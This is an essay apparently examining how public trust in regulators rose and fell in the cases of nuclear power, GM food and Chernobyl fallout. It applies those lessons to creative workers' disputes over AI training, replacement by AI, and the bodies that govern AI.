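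James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the AEC in 1971, told the industry that the agency would stop fighting its political battles and act as a referee. The results were mixed, and critics still compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. Congress split the agency in a law that President Gerald Ford signed on October 11, 1974. The NRC and a separate agency for energy research opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Public distrust was only part of the reason for the split. Nixon had asked Congress for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 because he wanted plants licensed faster.

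A journalist who had covered the AEC wrote in Public Utilities Fortnightly that the attacks were "probably terribly unfair", because the regulatory staff had been scrupulous and often challenged the rest of the agency. According to the NRC history, the staff also imposed requirements against the industry's wishes. Both sources are friendly to nuclear regulation, but they may well be right about the staff. But the public could see that the agency was promoting reactors and could not watch the staff at work.

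### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread the problem and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, until his staff worked out that there was too little oxygen for that. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

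The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no rise in cancer that could be attributed to the accident.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC four years after regulation had been separated from promotion. Inspectors often relied on the companies' own records without checking independently, and the NRC seldom used its power to fine.

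*Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports more than 40 polls of public reaction in the months after the accident. It appeared in *Resources*, the magazine of a Washington research institute. The polling firm Harris had for years asked Americans whether they favored building more nuclear plants.

| When | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
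| Shortly after it | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

The dip in the fall came when the Kemeny Commission published its report. A frank inquiry may improve safety but also remind people of what went wrong.

Public opinion began to shift before the accident. By October 1978, Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community by 56 to 35 percent, and those figures hardly changed after the accident. Distrust of the AEC had been growing since at least 1971.

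In one poll after the Three Mile Island accident, 44 percent rated the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) performance positively and 41 percent negatively. Majorities consistently accused Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, of hiding the danger. People apparently blamed the company more than its regulator, which is somewhat reassuring for AI regulators. But without a rating of the NRC from before the accident, it isn't clear how much trust the agency lost.

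*Risk cognition and the public* reports surveys in 1979, 1980 and 1982 of people living within 50 miles of the accident. Most thought that nuclear plants should keep running with better safeguards, but most also thought that government and the utilities were still losing the public's trust. The second finding is their judgment of the public's trust and not necessarily a measure of their own.

### Inspections by the industry itself

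The Kemeny Commission also argued that meeting government rules does not guarantee safety, and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it worked around 2010.

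The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected every site every two years. A team of about 20 people did each inspection, which took five to six weeks, two of them at the plant. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

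Political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes what his publisher calls the "surprising success" of the nuclear industry's self-regulation. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one company's plant could ruin all the companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also calls the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but it points to outside pressure. The industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to INPO members, and INPO once got two top executives at a plant's owner fired by passing damaging information to the NRC. Without an insurer and a regulator behind it, INPO would have had much less power over a company that ignored its peers.

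The oil spill commission drew a similar conclusion. It contrasted INPO with a voluntary program, begun in 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let big investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the program in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

INPO is a good test of whether self-regulation can make an industry safer, but a poor test of whether it can win public trust, because the public never sees INPO's grades. In 1984 the antinuclear Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for INPO's reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and the NRC refused. A federal appeals court ruled for the NRC, seven to four, in August 1992. It held that the government may keep business information secret if a company provides it voluntarily and would not normally publish it, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading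 Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). Secrecy probably makes plant managers more open with inspectors, but it also means the public must rely on what the industry or the NRC tells it.

By 1990 many people did not trust the NRC. It proposed to stop regulating radioactive material that would expose nobody to more than 1 millirem a year, a hundredth of the limit it was then adopting for the public. Critics accused it of trading lives for the industry's profits. At public meetings, people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC dropped the plan.

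A decade of INPO inspections and tougher federal rules had not restored trust. That decade also included the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, after which 78 percent of Americans in one poll opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. Some critics thought the regulator really was weak. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* concluded after a two-year investigation that the NRC had left serious safety problems unresolved for nearly 20 years.

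AI companies that rely on their own safety governance face a similar problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that some technical methods of proving a company has followed its rules mean little unless a trusted outside body vouches for the proof.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

The European Union began approving GM crops in 1996. Like the AEC, the European Commission had a double role. Its research and enterprise departments had promoted biotechnology since the early 1980s, according to the political scientists Tiberghien and Papic, while other officials handled approvals.

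In March 1996 the British government, which had spent years assuring people that beef was safe, announced that mad cow disease had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans. GM crops had nothing to do with the disease, but the Pew Charitable Trusts cite this and other food scares as a reason European consumers were wary of GM food. Distrust seems to have spread from beef to the officials responsible for food, and from them to GM food.

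From October 1998 the EU approved no new GM products. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM ingredients. People call this halt a de facto moratorium because no law imposed it. The United States challenged it in 2003 at the World Trade Organization, whose panel found that a general moratorium had been in effect, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties and law.

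In 2002, the EU founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). It gives scientific advice on whether a food is safe, and the European Commission and national governments decide whether to allow the food. Much like the NRC, EFSA was meant to keep the people who judge safety apart from those with other aims.

National governments continued to disagree about GM food. On May 19, 2004, the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet corn made by Syngenta, the first new approval since 1998, after a committee of national representatives and then the EU's ministers failed to reach a decision (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*). According to a Brussels statement carried by Times Higher Education (2004), EFSA had by then given a favorable opinion on NK603, a maize made by Monsanto. Debates over new GM imports in the following months also ended in deadlock, and the Commission approved NK603 itself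 that October, according to a chronology on the Czech site Enviweb. The new agency could judge a product safe, but many governments objected to GM food for reasons that a safety opinion did not address, or did not want to be seen voting for it.

A search found no survey that asked Europeans the same question about trust in food regulators before and after EFSA opened, so there is no good evidence that the agency raised or lowered trust. The closest baseline comes from comparative studies published in the 1980s, which described Americans as less trusting of government officials than Europeans and more skeptical of new technologies, according to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*. Twenty years later, Europeans were resisting GM food while most Americans did not realize how much of it they were eating. European distrust therefore did not come from a fixed national habit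 of suspicion. People who trust their regulators today could stop trusting them within a decade or so.

### Sheep farmers and scientists in Cumbria

In May 1986, rain deposited Chernobyl fallout on the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England. Government scientists soon found lamb there with 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram, 50 percent above the legal limit. On June 20 the agriculture ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. Restrictions eventually covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep across the UK, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

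The restrictions were expected to last three weeks, but the last of them ended only in 2012. The ministry's advice had relied on a false model of how caesium behaves in upland soil. Scientists also set up a field experiment with sheep confined to a plot. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* recounts that the farmers warned the scientists that they could learn nothing from confined sheep about sheep that roam the hills, and that the scientists ignored the advice.

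The sociologist Brian Wynne studied how Cumbrian sheep farmers responded to scientists' advice. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), he argued that people's trust depends on their relationship with the institution giving the advice and on how the advice affects their sense of who they are. This contradicts what he and others call the deficit model, the view, often held by officials, that people distrust science because they don't know enough of it. The farmers knew a great deal about their sheep and their land, but the scientists treated that knowledge as worthless and presented their own uncertain predictions as fact.

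The Times Higher Education review doubted that identity explains so much. A simpler explanation is that the experts were wrong and the farmers noticed. Both explanations fit what happened, and telling them apart would require studying farmers who received correct advice from equally dismissive scientists. *The science of the lambs* (Collins and Pinch, 2014) quotes a farmers' union representative as saying, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" The remark suggests that the scientists' manner mattered as well as their accuracy.

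Wynne (2008) later complained that many readers, including critics, had taken his work to be only about who counts as an expert. He thought that such disputes are also about which concerns matter. If an agency tells an illustrator worried about losing work that an AI model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the information is true and useful, but it doesn't address her worry, and she may conclude that the agency considers it unimportant. Call-center workers, like the farmers, also know things that testers may not, such as which customers a chatbot will mislead. An agency that asked them might learn something and earn some trust. Wynne studied one group in one crisis, so applying his work to AI oversight is only a reasonable guess.

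### Losing trust faster than gaining it

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) blamed conflicts over risk on a system that destroys trust, in which open government and changes in technology and society expose every mistake. He thought the public was neither ignorant nor irrational about risk. He also argued that trust is much easier to lose than to gain, which he called the asymmetry principle.

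His evidence came from college students, who rated how much each of 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear plant in their community would change their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, had much larger effects than good news, such as a year without problems. The only good news that made a substantial difference was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have the legal power to shut it down.

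That exception fits procedural justice theory, since the board would give residents a real say. Such a board also goes well beyond anything AI oversight offers. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, can't stop a model's release, let alone give the public that power.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about GM food. Bad news again had a larger effect than good news, but people's existing views also mattered. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) similarly found, in one survey about the nuclear industry and another about the food supply, that both the kind of news and people's initial trust made a difference. So trust is less fragile than the asymmetry principle alone suggests, at least for an institution that people already trust to some degree. New AI agencies have not yet built up any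 trust, and most people would probably judge them by what they already think of government or of AI.

All of this research asked people to imagine their reactions to news, whereas the Harris polls followed a real event. The lead held by supporters of new nuclear plants shrank by 25 points within weeks of Three Mile Island, and they had regained 18 of those points by August. These changes are not a direct measure of trust in anyone, but a drop that large does not have to be permanent.

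### From a small event to a large reaction

The Three Mile Island accident released very little radiation, but the nuclear industry lost public support for years afterward. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) gives a general account of how this happens, in two stages. In the first, news outlets, scientists, activists and friends pass on information about an event, and each may make it sound more or less alarming. In the second, people and institutions respond, for instance by avoiding a product or demanding new laws, and the effects can spread to companies and industries that had no part in the event.

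A later paper, also called *Social amplification of risk*, tested this on 128 real hazard events and found that media coverage and public perception substantially shaped an event's social and economic impact, beyond its physical harm. Nearly everybody in France had heard of the Three Mile Island accident, but its effect on support for nuclear power varied considerably between countries, according to Resources' *The accident heard around the world*.

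The framework starts from the experts' estimate of a risk and is meant to explain why the public's reaction is larger or smaller. In Cumbria the experts' estimate was wrong, so a farmer who expected the trouble to last longer than three weeks was not exaggerating. This problem is worse for AI and jobs, because economists don't agree on how many jobs AI has eliminated. Without an agreed estimate, nobody can say whether the public is overreacting or by how much.

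Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, points out that people can play a risk down as well as amplify it. When a firm announces layoffs and blames AI, reporters cover it and workers elsewhere start to worry, but there is no event to report when a hundred firms each hire two fewer graduates. Public anger over AI may therefore follow announcements by large companies more closely than it follows the number of people who lose out.

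### Why safety tests don't settle a dispute over jobs

Some bodies that oversee AI have a double role like the AEC's. The European Commission enforces the AI Act and also wants European companies to build and use more AI. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the government department in charge of growing Britain's AI industry. The NRC's record suggests that moving the safety staff into a separate agency would help only if the new agency also behaved differently.

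*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers who use nuclear safety rules as a model for AI are fairly optimistic. For example, they propose requiring developers to show that a system's risk is below a set level. The comparison makes sense for dangers such as cyberattacks. Utilities, regulators and protesters argued bitterly about reactors, but none of them wanted a meltdown, so better evidence about cooling systems could at least narrow their disagreement.

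The call-center worker is in a different position, because he loses his job if the chatbot works well. If a testing agency finds it safe and reliable, his employer has one more reason to install it, and more thorough testing makes that finding more convincing. Eiser and White (2005) note in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* that people tend to trust those they see as knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves, and that patients trust doctors partly because doctors share their concerns. Careful tests can show that an agency is knowledgeable and honest, but not that it shares the worker's concern about his job.

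Nuclear power and GM food also produced winners and losers. Seed companies and farmers stood to gain from GM crops, while shoppers saw little benefit and bore any risk. The dispute over warm water from nuclear plants was partly about who should pay to protect fish, and it faded once utilities agreed to pay for cooling towers and ponds. For workers displaced by AI, the equivalent would be companies paying for wages, retraining or licensing fees, and someone with the power to make them pay would have to order it.

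An AI testing agency doesn't have that power, and it is unclear how it should say so. The farmers' representative in Cumbria welcomed a scientist who admitted the limits of his knowledge. The AEC was truthful about the limits of its authority but got no credit for it, perhaps because it was also lobbying to keep those limits. An agency that openly said jobs were outside its remit, and asked lawmakers to give the task to somebody, would be a better test of whether candor helps.

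## Creative workers and the institutions that govern AI

An agency that tests AI models for danger has no authority over a call-center worker's job. But governments write copyright law, so they do have authority when an illustrator objects that companies trained image generators on her pictures. Creative workers have therefore had public bodies to argue with over AI, and their disputes since 2023 give some idea of which of those bodies they trusted.

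Creative workers have two main grievances. Companies copied their work to train AI without asking or paying, and AI may now replace them. An illustrator would have only the second grievance if she lost her clients to a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures, none of them hers. Governments can decide whether companies need permission to train AI on creative work, but her clients could still choose the generator over her.

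### The Hollywood strikes and later contracts

In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and actors for 118. Both groups had complaints about pay as well as AI, but AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to settling the actors' strike, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*.

The screenwriters' union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), won a rule that AI cannot count as a writer and that AI-generated text is not "literary material", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Writers' credits and pay depend on who wrote the literary material, so a studio that gives someone a chatbot's draft to fix shouldn't be able to treat the chatbot as the first writer. Writers may use AI if the company agrees. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios get performers' informed consent and pay them fairly for digital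 replicas, computer-made copies of a person's face, body or voice.

Both unions negotiated again in 2026. The writers' new contract runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. It also requires a company to notify the union in writing if it licenses scripts, or the films and shows made from them, to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. According to the WGA's summary, the union can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers, but it has no right to refuse the license.

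The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* noted that the union's first summary of the deal contained little about AI. The union had put much of its effort into its health fund, which was running short partly because the industry had shrunk and fewer writers had jobs. The contract should bring the fund at least $321 million more. Writers losing work for whatever reason apparently needed health insurance more urgently than new rules on AI.

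The actors wanted more protection against "synthetic performers", characters that AI generates without copying any particular person. Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*, described the union's plan for a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a human one. If a human actor cost $1,200 a day and a synthetic one cost $200, the studio would pay a $1,000 fee and save nothing by replacing the human. The "Tilly tax" is named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress.

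The main AI provision in the final contract was a test rather than a fee. Producers may use a synthetic performer only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital replica. Union leaders argue that the test and an arbitration clause will limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases, according to RedShark News. Whether they do will depend on how arbitrators interpret "significant additional value." A studio could claim that a character who never ages or gets tired adds such value, and if an arbitrator agreed, the test would protect actors much less than the fee would have.

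Members approved the actors' contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, but only 19.3 percent of those eligible voted, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. So about 18 in every 100 eligible members voted for it. Those who didn't vote may have been content, or may have thought their vote would change nothing.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told a labor meeting in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. The union does not seem to have given up on government, since he also asked Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give people ownership of their own voice and likeness. In an earlier statement, SAG-AFTRA called AI an "existential threat" to creative workers' livelihood and art, and thanked a group of senators for consulting them.

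Crabtree-Ireland trusted companies much less. In an October 2023 speech at UNESCO, the UN's culture agency, he predicted that they would cut staff, exploit other people's work and lobby against every law that limited AI. Actors who fear replacement mostly blame studios and AI companies, and they want government to restrain those companies. That fits the argument that people can want regulation because they distrust business. But Crabtree-Ireland is a union leader who needs politicians' help and has good reason to be polite to them, and actors who have been out of work for a year may think less of Congress than he does.

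### The UK's copyright consultation

On December 17, 2024 the British government opened a consultation on how copyright law should treat AI training. It offered four options:

- leave the law as it was;
- require a license in every case;
- let developers copy any work they could lawfully get access to;
- let them copy such works unless the owner had opted out in a form that software can read.

The government announced at the outset that it preferred the last option.

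Under British law, a company that copies a picture in Britain to train a commercial model usually needs the owner's permission. The opt-out plan would have allowed the copying unless the owner objected. Suppose an illustrator has pictures on her own website, 40 clients' sites and strangers' social media pages. She can add a notice to her own site telling web crawlers (programs that collect pages) to keep out, but she has no control over the other copies. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents British creators' organizations, told the government that opting out would be impossible for anyone with a large body of work.

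The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, which closed on February 25, 2025, received 11,520 responses. Only 3 percent supported the opt-out plan and 10 percent wanted to leave the law alone, according to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rest chose one of the other two options or expressed no clear preference. Most respondents came from the creative industries, so most presumably wanted stronger copyright.

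These figures don't measure what British creators as a whole think, because people chose whether to respond. Many copied or adapted campaigners' template letters, and officials counted each one separately. Someone who signs a template may hold the opinion as firmly as someone who writes five pages, but a campaign reaches people who are already angry. The 3 percent figure is better evidence of how well the opponents had organized.

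The government's plan had angered creators, and it also had few supporters among the AI companies it was meant to help. Google supported a modified version, but several other developers wanted a blanket exception with no opt-out. They expected so many owners to opt out that the plan would make little practical difference.

Meanwhile, Parliament was debating a bill on the use of data, and critics used it to press for more protection for copyright owners. Creators who distrusted ministers found allies in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, which repeatedly voted against the government as the two houses sent the bill back and forth. The government finally agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment of all four options by March 18, 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026).

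In the report, the government dropped its preference for the opt-out plan. It will not change copyright law until it is confident a reform would help both the creative industries and the wider economy. In the meantime it will gather more evidence, stay out of the licensing market, and work with companies on voluntary standards for disclosing what they train on. It also proposed to end Britain's copyright protection for works made entirely by computers, and to explore a new right over one's voice and likeness. Lawyers at Osborne Clarke expected a consultation on that right in summer 2026.

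Creators saw the UK government's original plan as too favorable to technology companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Part of the problem was that the government announced its preference before asking for their views. Officials read every response, so creators had what Tom Tyler calls voice, but they had reason to doubt the government's neutrality.

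By changing its mind, the government showed that the consultation was real. This may have won back some confidence, though nobody seems to have measured it. The result did little for individuals. Many who defended the current law complained that they couldn't enforce it. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that it was hard even to get a response from large AI firms, that few licensing deals benefited individual creators, and that payments would be very small. Publishers were doing better, and 39 percent of Independent Publishers Guild members had already licensed content to AI companies or were in talks to do so.

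Courts had not helped creators much either. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a British court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an illegal copy of the pictures it had learned from, because there was no evidence that it contained copies of them. Getty Images had not licensed its pictures for that use, but the training took place abroad, outside the reach of British copyright law. The ruling was under appeal when the government published its report. It could look to the illustrator as if the law gave creators a right but no way to use it.

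Her distrust could then spread to the UK AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the department run by the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, who announced in March 2026 that the government no longer had a preferred option on copyright. Someone who thinks the department favors AI companies has a reason to doubt the institute's testers too, though the institute played no part in the copyright plan. The consultation responses don't show whether anyone doubted the testers for this reason, because the government asked about copyright, not safety testing.

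### Rightsholders and the EU's code of practice

The European Union already has an opt-out rule much like the one Britain abandoned. Under a 2019 law, companies may copy works to analyze them unless the owner has opted out. The AI Act also requires companies that make general-purpose models to have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including these opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data.

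The voluntary code of practice sets out how a company can meet such duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, including copyright owners, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Groups representing creators and copyright owners took part throughout but grew less and less satisfied with the results. In a letter published by the magazine publishers' association EMMA, they told the Commission that the second draft of the code moved further from the aims of the AI Act than the first. They wrote "we cannot support it" of the next version in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*. The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025.

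On July 30, 40 organizations rejected the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the accompanying guidelines and the template for training summaries. In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), they said the European Commission had "largely ignored" the people the copyright rules were meant to protect and was selling out the creative industries to AI companies. They called the outcome "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". Two days later the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared the code an adequate way to show compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

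Companies that sign the code promise that their crawlers will obey refusals posted on websites. They also promise to try to prevent their models from producing material that infringes copyright, and to name a contact who will handle complaints. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organizations, saw "notable gains" over earlier drafts.

AI companies were unhappy for other reasons. Music Business Worldwide's *Creative industries slam EU AI Act implementation as ‘betrayal’* reports that Meta refused to sign, saying the code went far beyond the AI Act, while Google agreed to sign. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of balance, because each side has a reason to complain whatever the result, though officials sometimes take them as a sign of it.

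The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the code is voluntary and that some AI companies had not signed it, and called current ways of opting out "often impractical". The European Commission defended itself in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), describing the code as a flexible tool that it would update with experience. It added that the AI Office supervises how all providers handle copyright, whether or not they have signed.

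The Commission also promised to review the 2019 copyright law. It was finishing a study of a registry that would recognize a work by a digital fingerprint of its content, instead of relying on a notice on each website. If that worked, the illustrator could register a picture once and refuse permission for every copy of it, including those on her clients' sites. The officials did not respond to the accusation that they had ignored creators' comments on the drafts, so their promises of future improvements are unlikely to satisfy people who felt that nobody had listened.

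The 40 organizations lost confidence in how the Commission was applying the AI Act, but not in the Act or the EU. They called on the Commission to enforce the Act properly, and on the European Parliament and national governments to step in. They would have had little reason to appeal to other parts of the system if they thought all of it was rigged. In David Easton's terms, they had withdrawn specific support but kept diffuse support.

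AEPO-ARTIS, one of the signatories, represents organizations that manage performers' rights. It had asked for the rules to cover companies that train their models outside Europe. In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for AI, confirmed that a company offering a model in the EU must respect opt-outs wherever the training takes place. Musicians could count on the Commission's "clear support" on this point, according to AEPO-ARTIS's *Commission states that GPAI models trained without respecting rights reservations*. This answer earned the Commission some goodwill within seven months of the charge of betrayal, though AEPO-ARTIS was still unhappy about how hard it is for an individual performer to opt out.

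AEPO-ARTIS also described a dispute among copyright owners. The three largest record companies had reached settlements and agreements in the United States with the music generators Suno and Udio. Musicians complained that nobody had told them how much money was involved or whether they would get any. According to AEPO-ARTIS, they were most upset that the agreements took no account of their choice to refuse. Much of their anger was at organizations that had made deals on their behalf, as it was when recording musicians turned against their own union in the 1950s.

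### Actors and California's vetoed safety bill

In September 2024, more than 125 Hollywood actors, directors, writers and musicians asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against disasters such as a severe cyberattack, and to be able to shut a model down. Developers would have chosen their own safeguards but would have had to share their plans with the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024).

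SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, even though nothing in it protected acting jobs. It was the first time the union had backed an AI bill that wasn't directly about its own industry. The signatories of a letter to Governor Newsom wrote that the bill "is not about protecting artists — it’s about protecting everyone." Jason Winston George, an actor who had helped negotiate the end of the 2023 strike, connected protecting artists with protecting everyone. He called performers "the canaries in the coal mine" and thought this was why union members were so outspoken about AI.

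If George is right, resentment over AI at work made actors more willing to support safety rules on weapons and cyberattacks, which is the opposite of spillover. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed talk of a robot uprising as mostly "fluff", but he backed the bill because he thought the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks.

The letter is weaker evidence about ordinary creative workers. Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill were in little danger of losing their livelihoods to AI. Many of the signatories were Democrats who had supported Newsom, and they might have signed a letter against powerful technology companies regardless of what was happening in film studios. Their request for a law also does not show whether they trusted the officials who would enforce it.

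Newsom had signed two bills on digital replicas a week earlier, with the union's leaders beside him, so actors already had protection for their own work when they asked for protection for everyone else. People may find it easier to support a safety agency after their own complaint has been addressed. If so, the case is weak evidence of what illustrators or call-center workers would do, since they have had no such success.

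The week of the letter also shows how quickly goodwill can turn into suspicion. A person in touch with the signatories told The Verge that some felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great publicity while he prepared to veto the broader bill, SB 1047, though others still trusted him to do the right thing. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he then vetoed SB 1047 and set up a working group on the most advanced models, and the group's work led to a narrower bill.

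Any damage the veto did to SAG-AFTRA's relations with Newsom didn't stop the two sides from cooperating. In October 2025 the union's leaders thanked him for signing another law on performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

The union's later choices also raise doubts about how much it valued safety regulation for its own sake. In March 2026 the Trump administration published a national AI policy plan that would stop states from making their own AI rules. SAG-AFTRA said it "strongly supports" the plan, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. Eighteen months earlier, the union had campaigned for the kind of state law that the plan could block. Its statement welcomed the parts about digital replicas and human creativity, and the passages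 that TheWrap quotes don't mention state laws. The simplest reading is that the union will work with any government that protects performers, and that its support for safety rules is secondary to that goal.

### Training without consent and the fear of replacement

The measures in these disputes mostly deal with one grievance or the other.

| Measure | Use of work for training | Replacement by AI |
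|---|---|---|
| UK opt-out plan, dropped in 2026 | Owners could refuse, if they managed to mark every copy | No protection |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Companies that sign must obey refusals that software can read | No protection |
| Writers' contract, 2023 | Not the main subject | AI cannot take a writer's credit |
| Writers' contract, 2026 | Union must get notice of licenses and can ask for talks | Keeps the 2023 protection |
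| Actors' contract, 2023 | Consent and pay for digital replicas, but not for training in general | Makes it harder to replace an actor with her own replica |
| Actors' contract, 2026 | Adds to the 2023 protections | Synthetic performers only where they add significant value |

In the British and European disputes, which were mainly about AI training, creators accused public bodies of siding with AI companies. The fear of replacement was stronger in Hollywood, where actors directed their anger at companies and kept asking governments for help. On this evidence, anger over training without consent is more likely than fear of replacement to turn creators against the officials who govern AI.

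Creators may blame government more for proposing to treat their silence as permission to use their work than for the loss of work itself. The proposal is a decision they can object to, with a minister's name on it, whereas nobody in government decides that an advertising agency will stop hiring illustrators. Illustrators may wish that officials would intervene, but a failure to act is less visible than a proposal that helps the other side.

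Still, people may care so much about training because they fear replacement. One template letter in the British consultation combined both concerns, warning that small creators were "the most vulnerable to being out-competed by AI models trained on their work". Some respondents were hostile to AI in general and to its possible effects on the creative industries, while others saw benefits in it and objected only to how developers had behaved.

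The law that British creators defended already lets researchers copy works for computer analysis without permission, as long as the purpose isn't commercial and they have lawful access. Creators who wanted to keep that law were therefore accepting some copying without consent, although not all of them may have known about this exception. They seem to object to copying by businesses that will compete with them. If so, the prospect of being replaced is part of what makes copying without consent so offensive to them, and the two grievances can't be fully separated.

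AEPO-ARTIS reported that musicians reacting to the Suno and Udio agreements were more upset that their refusals had been disregarded than about the secrecy over money. This would fit a grievance that is partly about having a say. But AEPO-ARTIS's members manage performers' rights, so they have an interest in how much weight a refusal carries.

The most vocal groups in the copyright disputes had more to gain from consent than from keeping people in work. The 40 signatories of the European statement included unions of actors, musicians and journalists, but also record companies, film producers and publishers. A record company can earn money by licensing its catalog to an AI firm and save money by hiring fewer musicians, so it has much more reason to campaign for permission and payment than against replacing workers. If workers had written the statement without the companies, they might have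 said more about jobs. Consent may therefore be prominent in these disputes partly because the groups that favored it had the money to lobby in Brussels.

This makes the views of individual creative workers important, but the disputes are only rough evidence of them. The British consultation attracted people who were already involved, and the Hollywood letter came from some of the most successful people in the industry. The vote on the actors' contract was open to every eligible member, but it covered a whole package that included pay and pensions. None of the three recorded whether people had lost work to AI and whether they trusted a regulator.

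A survey of how losing work to AI affects creative workers' trust in the bodies that oversee it would need to draw names at random from a union's membership list or a register of self-employed artists. An open link on social media would mostly attract people who already had something to say about AI. The survey would also need to ask separately whether companies had trained on the person's work, whether clients had replaced them with AI, and how much they trusted each public body. An illustrator may know that she has lost commissions without knowing why, and she may only suspect that a company used her pictures, since the summaries companies publish of their training data list websites and not individual works. Her beliefs about both would affect her trust even if they were wrong.

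An experiment could separate the causes better. Researchers could randomly assign illustrators to read one of four accounts of a new image generator. The accounts would differ in whether its maker had paid for the pictures it used and whether magazines were using it instead of hiring people. The illustrators would then rate their trust in the copyright ministry, the AI testing institute and an unrelated body such as the food safety agency.

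| | Magazines keep hiring illustrators | Magazines use the generator instead |
|---|---|---|
| Company paid for the pictures | Neither grievance | Replacement only |
| Company took the pictures | Training only | Both grievances |

If trust in the copyright ministry fell only among readers of the two accounts in which the company took the pictures without consent, the lack of consent would be the cause. If it fell only among readers of the two accounts in which magazines stopped hiring, the cause would be replacement. If it fell sharply only among people who read about both, creators would be objecting to a competitor built from their own work, and a licensing fee might not be enough to settle the matter. The ratings of the testing institute would show whether either grievance also lowers trust in a body that has no power over copyright or hiring.

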